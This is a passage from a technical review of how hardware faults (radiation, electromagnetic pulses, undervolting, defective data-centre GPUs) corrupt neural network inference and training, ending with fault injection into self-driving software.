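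A network with 16 attention heads had 5.3 times the silent corruption rate of one with 8. The team attributes this to the number of heads, because doubling the size of a single head barely changed its error rate. Few corruptions in any of the networks changed the label.

A beam test shows that an output is wrong but not which bit flipped. To narrow down the source, Coelho and colleagues irradiated the chip while it ran separate pieces of two networks, recorded the wrong results and inserted them into the complete networks in software. The transformer layers had the highest error rate, but their errors rarely changed the label. Errors in the first step, which turns patches of the image into tokens, changed the label in about 15% of cases in one network and 20% in the other. Running this step twice would protect against these errors and add little computation.

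Google has also tested a data-centre TPU for use in satellites. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes tests in a proton beam that covered both the processor and its stacked memory. The results are stated per *rad*, a unit of absorbed radiation, and 1 rad corresponded to about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives the expected dose in orbit as about 150 rad per year behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium. Combining the two gives a rough annual rate for one chip:

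| Event | Average dose per event | Events per year in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent corruption | 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on the program | 7.5 to 10 |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 rad | 3.4 |
| System crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 |

The calculation assumes that a rad in orbit causes as many errors as a rad in the beam, although orbital radiation contains other particles and energies. At these rates, a satellite with 1,000 busy chips would have 20 to 30 silent corruptions a day. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* suggests handling such errors with ECC or with detection and recovery. The tested memory already had ECC, so detecting the silent corruptions would probably require checking the computation itself.

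Beam tests usually start with healthy chips and count the brief faults that particles cause, so they cannot measure how often worn transistors or manufacturing defects corrupt data.

### Electromagnetic pulses on stored weights

An electromagnetic pulse can also corrupt real hardware, and it costs far less than beam time. Breier and colleagues stored the weights of four image classifiers in a 4 MB memory chip, exposed the chip to a pulse and read the weights back. They then ran the damaged networks on an ordinary GPU. A pulse corrupted up to about 15% of the chip's bytes, so the results are not comparable with those for a single bit flip.

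The networks were too large for the chip, so the team damaged one segment of up to 4 MB at a time. The table shows VGG11's accuracy in percent; random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Format | No fault | First segment damaged | Middle segment damaged | Last segment damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| FP16 | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62.8 |
| INT8 | 68.2 | 0.15 | 68.1 | 54.1 |
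| INT4 | 68.2 | 0.07 | 65.0 | 20.2 |

The good FP16 result for the last segment may be partly because that segment was only 1.4 MB. Integer weights held up better in the middle of the network, even though a full INT8 segment contains four times as many weights as an FP32 one. But damage to the first segment ruined the network in every format, so limiting the size of each error was not enough to protect that segment.

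The pulse's errors also happened to be less harmful to integers, because it often changed bytes to 11111110. Four such bytes form an FP32 weight of about −1.7 × 10^38, and two form a NaN in FP16. In INT8, the same byte is the code −2, which is close to zero. A disturbance that produced 01111111 instead would give the largest INT8 code, 127, and could do more damage.

### Pulses on a complete inference chip

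In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) applied single pulses to a packaged accelerator with a network already loaded. They ran 256 trials for each row of the table and measured accuracy on 512 images per trial.

| Network | Chip during the pulse | Unchanged | Smaller change in accuracy | Lasting collapse | Hang or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
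| ResNet-18 | Running | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | Running | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | Running | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | Idle | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Idle | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | Idle | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

After a lasting collapse, accuracy stayed below 5% until the team reloaded the network, but the chip kept returning answers without an error message. In 12 of the 22 collapses the team examined closely, the network gave every image the same label. Checking the network only when it is loaded would miss these failures, since pulses also caused them while the chip was idle. The team suggests classifying a few reference images at regular intervals and reloading the network if the answers change.

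The collapses resemble those in software experiments where a corrupted weight stays in place, but the team could not tell whether the pulse had damaged weights, instructions or settings. The percentages are not failure rates for normal use, because the team targeted a sensitive spot on a single device. The team also did not run an equally long test without pulses to rule out other causes.

### Changing the circuit on an FPGA board

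An *FPGA* is a chip whose configuration memory determines its circuits. Flipping a bit in that memory can change a logic function or a connection, and the change lasts until the memory is rewritten. An experimenter can therefore imitate a permanent defect in real hardware and know which bit caused it.

In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025) compared this method with software injection in 14 image classifiers. They injected 5,000 faults per network in each campaign and tested every fault on 500 images.

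| Effect on the 500 images | Configuration bit on the board | Weight in software | Activation in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Scores change, labels do not | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Up to 10% of labels change | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 10% of labels change | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Hang or crash | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

The team concludes that software injection underestimates the impact of faults. This is true among faults that have any effect. About 90% of those on the board changed at least one label, compared with 50% for weights and 25% for activations. But of all injected faults, only 12.5% of those on the board changed a label, compared with 50% of those in weights. Many configuration bits control no active circuit, which explains much of the masking on the board.

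The board also used INT8, while the software campaigns used FP32. The result for weights is surprising even for FP32. A quarter of the flips changed more than 10% of the labels, whereas Hong and colleagues' results would suggest that at most a few percent of flips do so.

The comparison between networks depends less on these totals. The mix of mild and severe effects was similar in all 14 networks on the board but varied widely in software. A software ranking of the networks would therefore be a poor guide to which one is safest against faults in this accelerator's circuits.

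## Chips and memories run below their rated voltage

Lowering the supply voltage also causes faults in real hardware, but engineers do it to save energy. The energy a circuit uses to switch between 0 and 1 is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so a 20% cut in voltage reduces switching energy by about 36% (1 − 0.8²). Suppose this cut gives stored weights a bit error rate of 0.1%. About 0.8% of 8-bit weights (1 − 0.999^8) would then have at least one wrong bit, or about 8,000 weights in a network of a million.

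Manufacturers rate their chips well above the voltage at which errors begin, to allow for weaker chips and bad operating conditions. A chip can therefore run somewhat below its rated voltage without errors, but errors increase steeply once they begin.

### A wide safe margin and a narrow band of errors

Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, lowered the voltage of three identical FPGA boards running five image classifiers. The rated voltage was 850 millivolts (mV). On average, accuracy stayed normal down to 570 mV, a safe margin of 280 mV. It then fell quickly over the next 30 mV, and at 540 mV the boards stopped responding.

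Lowering the voltage to the bottom of the safe margin gave 2.6 times as many operations per watt with no loss of accuracy. Lowering it further, to the crash point, added another 43% but reduced accuracy.

The lowest safe voltage varied by 31 mV across the three boards, about the width of the error band. A setting that causes no errors on one board could therefore ruin accuracy on another of the same model.

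The team also slowed the clock to give late signals more time. At 540 mV, reducing it from 333 to 200 MHz restored full accuracy. The boards then did 25% more operations per watt than at 570 mV, but 30% fewer per second. At a given voltage in the error band, warmer boards were also more accurate. Heat usually has the opposite effect, but at such low voltages these circuits get faster as they warm up.

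### Weak cells and late signals

Low voltage affects memory and arithmetic differently. *MATIC* (Kim, Howe and colleagues, 2017) explains how it affects SRAM, the memory inside a processor chip. Each cell stores its bit in a loop of two small circuits that hold each other's state. Slight manufacturing differences make every cell favour either 0 or 1. At low voltage, reading a weak cell can flip it to its favoured value, which it then keeps for later reads. The weak cells are scattered at random, but a given chip has the same ones every time it runs at a given voltage. Cells that fail at one voltage usually fail at every lower voltage.

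When an arithmetic circuit runs below its rated voltage, a signal can arrive too late to be recorded correctly, depending on the numbers being processed. One addition may need a carry to travel through the whole circuit, while another finishes early. The same multiplier can therefore be right for some inputs and wrong for others. The high bits of a sum are the most prone to these errors because they wait for carries from all the lower bits.

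An injection experiment should model weak cells and late signals differently. For weak cells, the program should choose the faulty positions once for each simulated chip, use them for every input, and repeat this for many chips. Choosing new positions for each image would average out the damage and hide the worst chips. The program should also model the value each cell favours, because a cell that favours 1 causes no error where the correct bit is 1. If ones and zeros are equally common, 0.2% weak cells therefore give a bit error rate of only 0.1%. For late signals, the program should choose new errors for each operation and put them mainly in the high bits of the results.

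Ordinary ECC corrects only one bit per word, so it is inadequate when a memory has many weak cells. At a bit error rate of 0.1%, about 0.2% of 64-bit words contain two or more errors, and at 1% the share is 13.5%. But engineers can test a memory, record its weak cells and work around them. The University of Zaragoza's *Permanent-Fault tolerance in CNN accelerators* describes a design that reverses the order of the bits in some activations, so that a weak cell holds an unimportant bit. Running the activation memories at 0.54 volts instead of 0.6 saved 10.5% of their energy, compared with the 19% expected if energy depended only on the square of the voltage.

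Nobody can make such a map for late signals, so the chip has to slow its clock, or detect wrong results and repeat the calculation.

### Two early designs for unreliable memory

In *Minerva*, Reagen, Whatmough and colleagues (2016) designed an accelerator for small classifiers and tested it in simulation. They simulated memory cells at successively lower voltages to estimate how often reads would fail, then corrupted the weights at those rates in 500 trials. A circuit in the design flags reads that may be wrong, and the chip rounds the affected weights towards zero, since a missing weight usually does less harm than a huge one. They allowed all the energy-saving changes together to raise the error rate by no more than the normal variation between training runs, which was 0.14 percentage points for the digit classifier.

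Koppula, Orosa and colleagues (2019) studied DRAM, the larger memory outside the processor, in *EDEN*. Their system compares each number it loads with the network's normal range and replaces values outside that range with zero. In eight FP32 networks, this raised the tolerable bit error rate from 10^−7 to 10^−3. Replacing the value with the nearest limit of the range, as Ranger does with activations, gave lower accuracy, probably because a weight at the limit is still unusually large.

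Retraining with errors raised the tolerable bit error rate by another factor of five to ten. The team reports that SqueezeNet then lost less than 1% accuracy at a rate of 0.5%, and VGG-16 at 5%. The VGG-16 figure is surprisingly high, since at 5% about four in five FP32 weights contain at least one wrong bit. In the *Ares* experiments, which used neither repair nor retraining and allowed no loss of accuracy, the limit for VGG-16 was 4 × 10^−9.

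Real DRAM errors also have patterns that uniform random flips lack. Lower voltage mostly turned ones into zeros, while shorter waiting times mostly turned zeros into ones. The top exponent bit of a typical weight is 0, so low-voltage errors should be less dangerous than random flips at the same rate, and errors from short waiting times more dangerous. Some errors ran along memory columns, which in the team's layout held the same bit of many numbers, so one bad column could corrupt many top bits at once. FP32 networks collapsed earliest under this pattern.

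The team checked its software fault model by running LeNet on real memory from three manufacturers. Injected errors gave nearly the same accuracy as the real ones. As in *Ares*, the model matched the hardware well because it had been fitted to errors first measured on that hardware.

### Fault-aware training step by step

Fault-aware training exposes a network to errors while it is still learning, so that its weights adjust to them. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, repeat these steps for each batch of images:

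1. Clip every weight to a small range, such as −0.1 to 0.1.
2. Convert the weights to integer codes.
3. Run the batch with the correct codes and compute the gradients.
4. Flip each bit of the codes with probability p, run the same batch again and compute a second set of gradients.
5. Add the two sets and use the sum to update the original floating-point weights, which never contain the flips.

The next batch gets new random flips. Injecting errors from the first batch onward can prevent the network from learning at all, so the team starts injecting them only after the loss has fallen below a set value. Koppula and colleagues solve the same problem by starting without errors and raising the error rate every two passes through the data.

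The table shows the percentage of images that an 8-bit classifier mislabeled on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The last network was trained with a bit error rate of 1%.

| Training | No errors | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.32 | 11.28 | 32.05 | 68.65 |
| Clipped weights | 4.82 | 6.95 | 8.93 | 12.22 |
| Clipped weights and random flips | 4.90 | 6.36 | 7.41 | 8.65 |

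Clipping alone provides most of the protection, because training rewards confident answers and a network with small weights can be confident only by combining many of them. Smaller weights also have smaller errors, but the integer codes adapt to the smaller range, so a flip is just as large relative to the weights as before. To test this role of confidence, the team trained networks with less incentive to be confident. With weights clipped at 0.15 and 1% of bits flipped, these networks mislabeled 29.40% of inputs, compared with 13.08% for networks with the usual incentive.

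Rounding each weight to the nearest code, instead of cutting off the fraction, also lowered the classification error from 17.00% to 11.28% when 0.5% of bits flipped. Without flips, the two methods differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

*FAT* (Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to permanent faults in arithmetic units. During training, an extra layer replaces randomly chosen channels of activations with a constant. In the backward pass, it sets the gradients of those channels to zero, because the channels' original values did not affect the output. Without this training, one stuck channel could reduce the accuracy of a network with 1-bit weights from 84.57% to 50.83%.

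*Improved robustness of FPGA dataflow accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Noto, 2025) extends the method to already trained networks. The adapted networks resisted bit flips in software and on an FPGA board, although the faults on the board were also injected.

### Whether the robustness carries over

A network can learn to tolerate one particular set of errors without becoming robust in general. Stutz and colleagues trained a classifier with a fixed pattern of errors in 2.5% of the bits, and with that pattern it mislabelled 7.87% of images. They then kept only some of those errors, affecting 1% of the bits, as would happen if the voltage rose. The classifier now mislabelled 14.14% of images, even though it had been trained on all the remaining errors. It had apparently come to depend on the missing ones, much as Deutsch and colleagues' AlexNet seemed to adapt to a stuck bit.

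A network trained on one pattern of bit errors did far worse when the pattern changed. Even with clipped weights, it mislabelled 61.59% of images when a new random 2.5% of bits were wrong. This is a serious problem for manufacturers because every chip has its own weak cells.

Training with new random flips in every batch avoids most of this. The team tested such a network, trained at an error rate of 1.5%, on error patterns recorded from two real chips:

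| Chip | Wrong bits | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| First, errors scattered | 0.86% | 7.04% |
| First, lower voltage | 2.75% | 9.37% |
| Second, errors along columns | 0.14% | 6.00% |
| Second, lower voltage | 1.08% | 9.00% |

The robustness carried over to both chips and to higher and lower error rates. But errors in 1.08% of the second chip's bits reduced accuracy almost as much as errors in 2.75% of the first chip's, so the bit error rate alone does not predict the loss. A follow-up, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), also considers attackers who lower the voltage on purpose.

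Koppula and colleagues had less success when the training errors differed from the real ones. ResNet101 gained little from retraining with a fault model that fitted the memory badly, while retraining with a well-fitting model raised the error rate it could tolerate more than tenfold. Their method did not clip the weights during training, which may explain part of the difference.

Kim and colleagues trained a separate network for each chip, using a map of the memory cells that fail at low voltage. On a chip they had built, a digit classifier mislabelled 9.4% of images at the rated 0.9 volts. At 0.50 volts, it mislabelled 70.7% with normal training and 13.0% when trained with the map. The map is valid only while the same cells fail, so the chip monitors eight cells in each memory that are close to failing. Between inferences, a controller lowers the voltage until one of these cells fails, then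 raises it by one step. This keeps the error pattern stable as the temperature changes. However, a manufacturer would have to test every chip it sells and train a network for it.

### Late signals in language models

Repeating such training for a large language model is very expensive, so *ReaLM* focused on detecting harmful errors instead. It assumed that ECC protects memory and studied only timing errors, simulated by flipping high bits in the 32-bit results of integer matrix multiplications.

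In each block, the last multiplication in the attention step and the one that shrinks each token's row of numbers were much more sensitive than the others. Both come shortly before a normalisation step, where one huge value can distort a token's entire row. This may be another reason Huang and colleagues found the shrinking multiplication so fragile.

In the other multiplications, a few large errors or many small ones did little harm, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did much more harm. The proposed circuit therefore uses checksums to estimate how many errors exceed a certain size, and repeats the multiplication at the rated voltage only if there are too many. For the multiplication that produces the attention keys in OPT-1.3B, the best voltage was 0.72 volts, 20% below the rated 0.9. At that voltage, perplexity rose by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it.

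The best voltage ranged from 0.65 to 0.83 volts, depending on the multiplication. For the two sensitive multiplications, the saving was only 2% to 4%. A chip that can't change its voltage between multiplications would have to use one compromise voltage for the whole block, and would probably save less than the best figures.

### Measured and calculated savings

Only two of these teams measured the savings on hardware that was running a neural network.

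| Study | Reported saving | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reagen and colleagues, *Minerva* | 2.7 times less power from lower memory voltage | Simulated circuits and injected errors |
| Kim and colleagues | 3.3 times less energy per clock cycle | Measured on the team's own chip |
| Koppula and colleagues | 21% to 37% of DRAM energy | Simulated processors, with error rates from real memory |
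| Salami and colleagues | More than 3 times as many operations per watt | Measured on three FPGA boards |
| Stutz and colleagues | 20% to 30% of memory energy | Calculated from energy and error curves for real memory |
| *ReaLM* | 2% to 36%, depending on the multiplication | Circuit design tools and injected errors |

The measured savings are the largest, but they come mostly from removing the safety margin. Kim and colleagues achieved their 3.3-fold saving by running both logic and memory at 0.55 volts and slowing the clock from 250 to 17.8 MHz. At room temperature, memory errors began only at 0.53 volts. Tolerating errors by lowering the memory to 0.50 volts reduced the energy per cycle by only another 3%, from 20.60 to 19.98 picojoules, and made the digit classifier less accurate even with special training.

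The calculated figures use different baselines. Stutz and colleagues start from the lowest voltage without errors, so their 20% to 30% is the gain from tolerating errors alone, and it covers only memory accesses, not the whole chip. The *ReaLM* figures are relative to earlier protection methods, not to an ordinary chip at its rated voltage.

Energy savings in memory are also smaller as a share of a complete system's energy. For the accelerator Eyeriss running AlexNet, Koppula and colleagues estimate that low-voltage DRAM would save 26.8% of total energy in fully connected layers, which load many weights and use each one once. In convolutional layers, which reuse their weights, the saving would be 7%.

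## Training on machines found faulty in data centres

Some data-centre machines make errors at their normal settings, unlike low-voltage chips, which make errors because an engineer has reduced their safety margin. A few teams have trained language models on these faulty machines. Comparing the results with those from healthy machines shows the effects of real faults without assuming which bits go wrong.

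### Fifteen machines that had failed a test

Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines on which a cloud provider's tests had found silent corruption. The tests stressed the arithmetic units and communication links, and included a short language-model training run with known correct results. Some of the machines were healthy at first and began to fail these tests only after being used in training.

Ma and colleagues paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, with the same data and random seeds. The XLA compiler fixed the order of all operations, so any two healthy machines gave bit-for-bit identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the faulty hardware.

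Such differences accumulate because, once a wrong number has changed the weights, every later result differs too. The team used two methods to separate new errors from the effects of old ones.

*Computation synchronisation* isolates errors within one part of a block. After each attention step and each feed-forward network, a program compares the outputs of the two machines, counts the mismatches and overwrites the faulty machine's values with the healthy ones. It does the same with the gradients in the backward pass. The next part then starts from correct inputs, so any mismatch in its output must have arisen in that part.

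*Parameter synchronisation* isolates errors within one training step. The faulty machine computes the whole step alone, and the program compares its gradients with the healthy machine's. The healthy machine's updated weights replace the faulty machine's before the next step.

### Rare errors, frequent errors and bursts

The table shows six of the 15 machines. The second column comes from computation synchronisation on a 16-layer model. The third comes from parameter synchronisation on a 32-layer model the size of Llama 3 8B. It gives the norm of the gradient error in the worst step, as a share of the correct gradient's norm.

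| Machine | Wrong values in attention outputs | Largest gradient error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1 in 65,000 | 3.7% |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 3.7% |
| 2 | None | 0.2% |
| 3 | None | Almost 0 |

The error rates of machines 11 and 14 differ by a factor of more than 400 million, yet their largest gradient errors are similar. One reason is that the measurement suppressed errors. Machine 14 seldom produced an error in about 4,000 steps under computation synchronisation, but its gradients were wrong at every step under parameter synchronisation. The team attributes this difference to the chips being less busy when they stop to compare outputs. The rates in the second column are therefore probably too low.

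The errors also came in bursts. Machines 7 and 14 produced no mismatches most of the time and then many at once. On machines 10 and 11, the rate peaked in the first few steps, perhaps because starting a run puts a heavier load on the system.

In the worst case on machine 9, the average error among the wrong values in a feed-forward gradient was about 10^13 times the correct value. The wrong values were not necessarily large, because a relative error can be this high when the correct value is close to zero. Across all 15 machines, the error in a whole step's gradient never exceeded 5.1%.

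### Similar loss, different weights

The team then let the errors accumulate over 2,500 steps of pretraining. The loss on every faulty machine stayed nearly identical to the healthy machine's, while the weights drifted steadily apart. Machine 13's weights matched its healthy partner's exactly for about 450 steps and then diverged quickly.

The weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines, even though the machines' error rates were very different. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault only pushes training onto a new path, and that the shape of the loss surface then drives the paths apart. If so, drift alone does not show that a fault has damaged training, since the weights on two healthy machines that added the same numbers in a different order would probably drift apart as well.

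Fine-tuning, in which a finished model trains further on a specific task, gave a clearer test of quality. The team used every faulty machine to fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights separately on six sets of multiple-choice questions, for 90 runs in total. In 28 runs, the resulting model answered every test question the same way as the healthy machine's model. In 60 others, some answers differed but accuracy stayed similar.

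For comparison, the team fine-tuned on a healthy machine with the data in a different order. Apart from the two remaining runs, faults changed fewer answers than reordering did on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a set of science questions, reordering changed 14.6% of answers and six faulty machines changed more, up to 21.5%. All six scored higher than the healthy machine on that task, so the extra changes were not a sign of damage.

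The two remaining runs, both on machine 6, ended with an accuracy of 0%, though the machine performed normally on the other four tasks. In one run, the loss spiked near the end of training and had no time to recover, while earlier spikes on other machines faded. A score of 0% is worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. The team clipped gradients in all these runs, but this did not prevent the collapse.

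These experiments ran entirely on one faulty machine. In a large run, averaging gradients with those from hundreds of healthy machines would dilute most errors, but a single NaN would make the average NaN too.

### Training conditions that increase the damage

Researchers later used 12 faulty machines to test which training settings make faults more harmful. They trained a 24-layer language model for 5,000 steps and counted the machines on which the final loss was more than 0.5% above the healthy result. The setting β₂ controls how slowly Adam's average of squared gradients changes.

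| Learning rate | β₂ | Worst rise in loss | Machines above 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.17% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.32% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | One run diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.27% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 3.08% | 6 |

Training on the healthy machine also became less stable as either setting rose, so faults seem to amplify an existing instability. The β₂ result fits the earlier calculation, in which a high β₂ keeps a weight frozen for longer after one huge gradient.

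Most of the harm at the highest learning rate came early in training. When training started from a checkpoint saved after 2,000 steps on a healthy machine, the largest increase in loss dropped to 0.05%. But with a learning rate of 0.002 and a β₂ of 0.99, five machines still ended above the 0.5% limit after starting from a healthy machine's checkpoint.

Whether a faulty machine made errors could depend on the size of the model. One machine made no errors with the 24-layer model but produced NaNs with a model whose layers were almost three times as wide. Skipping the steps with NaNs did not stop training from diverging. The larger model may have kept the chips busier, or its calculations may have been more prone to numerical problems. A small test model may never trigger a real defect. An injection experiment would miss this effect, because an injector flips bits whatever the size of the model.

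### Faults in ByteDance's clusters

Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance studied faults that surfaced during the company's own training work. Only a quarter of the defective GPUs they examined had shown errors in tests before deployment. Another quarter failed within two months, and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began making errors, it usually made them more often over time.

Ordinary matrix multiplication was the first operation to go wrong on only 17% of the GPUs. On others, the first error appeared in attention, normalisation, averaging or the routing of tokens to experts. The team tested four GPUs with multiplication faults in several number formats. On their general-purpose cores, all four gave wrong results in FP32 or FP64, with three failing in each format. All four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16 on their tensor cores, which do most of the multiplication in language-model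 training.

A second group at the company searched for faults during training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses checksums and compares results that training already computes twice. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure such as a NaN. All the faults recurred on the same devices, so none looked like a one-off particle strike.

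Lei and colleagues identified the faults on eight machines. Three were in matrix multiplication, three in attention, one in normalisation and one in memory. One of the multiplication faults occurred only when a particular unit executed matrix instructions, and it produced wrong values at regular intervals, much like the patterns that Tung and colleagues found in simulated circuits. In the memory fault, one bit of a stored number changed between the forward and backward pass without triggering ECC. This is at least one real case, on protected hardware, of the single-bit memory flip that many software studies inject.

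Ma and colleagues also tried checksums on matrix multiplications, and these raised frequent alarms on only one of their machines. On the others, the faults may have been outside matrix multiplication, as on many of ByteDance's GPUs. The errors may also have been too small to detect, or the checks may have reduced the load that triggered them.

### Incident rates in large training runs

Few companies have published how often silent corruption occurs in their training runs. Meta reported six incidents in 54 days of Llama 3 training, out of 419 unexpected interruptions, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). The training used 16,384 GPUs, or about 21 million GPU-hours over that period.

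| Training | Incidents counted | GPU-hours per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 that interrupted training | 3.5 million |
| ByteDance | 3 with a visible failure | 12 million |
| ByteDance | All 18 | 1.9 million |

The counts are small, so the gap between the two companies' visible failures may be partly due to chance. The difference between ByteDance's two rows matters more because it suggests that counts of interruptions miss most incidents. At ByteDance's total rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days. This is close to the rate of one every week or two expected in *Gemini* (2023), although Google trains on its own chips. ByteDance's rate fell as the team removed faulty GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second.

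Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) counts corrupted training steps rather than faulty chips, and one bad chip can corrupt several steps. During the model's training, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or roughly one training step in 6,700. The system usually found the bad chip within minutes, whereas in earlier runs the search could take many hours.

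### How real faults compare with injected ones

On faulty machines, most corruption leaves the loss almost unchanged, but some causes spikes or NaNs. Altenbernd and colleagues found the same overall pattern with injected faults. Zheng and colleagues compared the two more directly by testing the same detectors on faulty GPUs and on injected errors.

| Detector | Real faults found | Injected faults found |
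|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss or gradient norm | 25% | 16% to 17% |
| Fixed limits on the optimiser's averages | 50% | 33% |
| Replaying the workload and comparing results | 100% | 91% |

Fault injection ranked the detectors correctly but underestimated how many real faults each would find. The replay system's 100% detection rate is probably too high, because many of the faulty GPUs had originally been found by that same system in the company's clusters.

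Injected faults differ from real ones most in their timing. Many injectors give every step the same chance of a fault, which spreads errors evenly over a run. Real errors cluster, and a long burst leaves the optimiser no error-free steps in which to recover. ByteDance's engineers restarted one job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in six of the runs, at different steps, and the engineers could not at first tell the fault from a software bug.

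Real faults also depend on the numbers being processed. One of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs made errors only when its inputs were in certain ranges, and Lei and colleagues saw the same on one of theirs. An injector normally flips a bit regardless of the values. A campaign with a single error rate also fails to capture the variation between machines. Tyagi and colleagues came closer to real hardware by varying the rate and taking their error patterns from circuit simulations.

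Errors may also arise in communication between machines, which fault injectors rarely cover. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes a training job in which a third of the machines suddenly held the same wrong data, which independent errors could not explain. Machines in such a job pass their summed gradients around a ring, so a value corrupted on the way reaches every machine further along. Lei and colleagues saw no communication faults, and Ma and colleagues assumed there were none when they copied correct values between machines.

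Experiments on real machines are worse than fault injection at locating a vulnerability. Xia and colleagues point out that Ma and colleagues, who compared whole attention steps, could not separate errors in the queries and keys from errors in the values. In Xia and colleagues' injections, whether the damage lasted depended on which of these the error was in.

### Machines that no test has caught

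All these machines had already failed a test or been suspected of faults, so the samples favour faults that an existing method can detect. Ma and colleagues' 15 machines had failed the provider's screening, which may have favoured defects that appear within a short test. A machine whose defect appears only after weeks of heavy load would have stayed in service.

The reported share of faulty machines that standard hardware tests find depends heavily on how the machines were selected. Lei and colleagues cite earlier production work in which such tests found about 70%. In Zheng and colleagues' sample, the hardware vendor's tools found 30%. The tests did worst in Lei and colleagues' own sample, where they found two of eight. All eight machines had passed strict stress tests before entering the cluster, and this screening had already removed machines whose faults were easy to detect.

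The length of the search also affects which machines are found faulty. In Elsen and colleagues' experience, a faulty machine usually gave a wrong result within 1,000 seconds and almost never took longer than 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. Some of ByteDance's faulty GPUs went days between errors, so a three-hour search could have missed them.

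## Faults injected into driving software

Most of the experiments so far judged a fault by the network's output or its training loss. A self-driving car acts on its outputs many times a second, so one wrong label may not affect where the car goes, but a small error in speed can cause a crash. To find out which faults are dangerous, researchers inject them into a complete *driving stack*, the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands, while it drives in a simulated world.

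### How a car absorbs a wrong output

Driving software typically has a perception stage that finds lanes and objects, a planning stage that chooses a path, and a control stage that issues commands. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used an injector called DriveFI to test two such systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They found that random faults rarely endangered the car.

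One reason is that the stack soon replaces a wrong value with one computed from new sensor data. It also combines several sensors and tracks objects over time, so one bad frame does not make it lose a pedestrian. The control stage smooths out sudden changes, and if the car still speeds up, later commands can correct it. In one run, the team corrupted the throttle in 30 consecutive frames, and the car then braked until it had undone the effect.

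Overlapping functions also help driving software tolerate faults. Corrupting Apollo's lane classification made the car leave its normal range of distances to obstacles or the lane centre in 43% of runs. DriveAV was much less sensitive to this fault, partly because it has a separate network that detects free road.

### A margin measured in metres

All these mechanisms need time and space to work. Jha and colleagues measure the available space by a safety margin:

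δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with the hardest comfortable braking. The car is safe while δ is above zero. On a straight road, d_stop is v²/(2a) for speed v and deceleration a.

Suppose a car drives at 33.5 m/s, about 120 km/h, and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 33.5²/10 = 112.2 metres to stop. With 114.2 metres of free road, its margin is 2 metres. A fault that adds 0.3 m/s to its speed raises the stopping distance to 114.2 metres and uses up the margin. If the margin had been 20 metres, the same fault would have left 18. If the car had been driving at 10 m/s, the fault would have lengthened the stopping distance by 0.6 metres.

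In one of the team's examples of this pattern, another car changed lanes in front of the simulated car and cut its margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car could no longer stop in time.

### From traffic violations to predicted hazards

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) connected a driving network to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The tool could corrupt sensor data, hardware values or the network's weights, and could delay or drop messages. It measured how often the car finished its route, how many traffic violations and accidents it had per kilometre, and how long after a fault the first violation occurred.

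In the preliminary results, delaying the network's commands clearly increased the number of violations. The longest delay was 30 frames, or two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. A bit-flip experiment that checks only the values of the outputs would miss this kind of fault. A successor, Kayotee, could also flip bits directly in the state of the GPU and CPU, according to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019).

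DriveFI addressed the failure of random injection to find hazards. The team flipped bits in the results of GPU instructions in 2,400 DriveAV runs. About 1.9% of the faults silently changed a driving command and 7.35% crashed or hung the software, but none endangered the car. By the 3/n rule, the true hazard rate in those freeway scenarios could still be as high as 0.125%.

The team therefore built a model to predict which faults would be dangerous. It is a *Bayesian network*, a graph in which the probable value of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. The links follow the data flow of the driving stack and connect each time step to the next. The team trained the model on runs with and without random faults, then searched for hazards in these steps:

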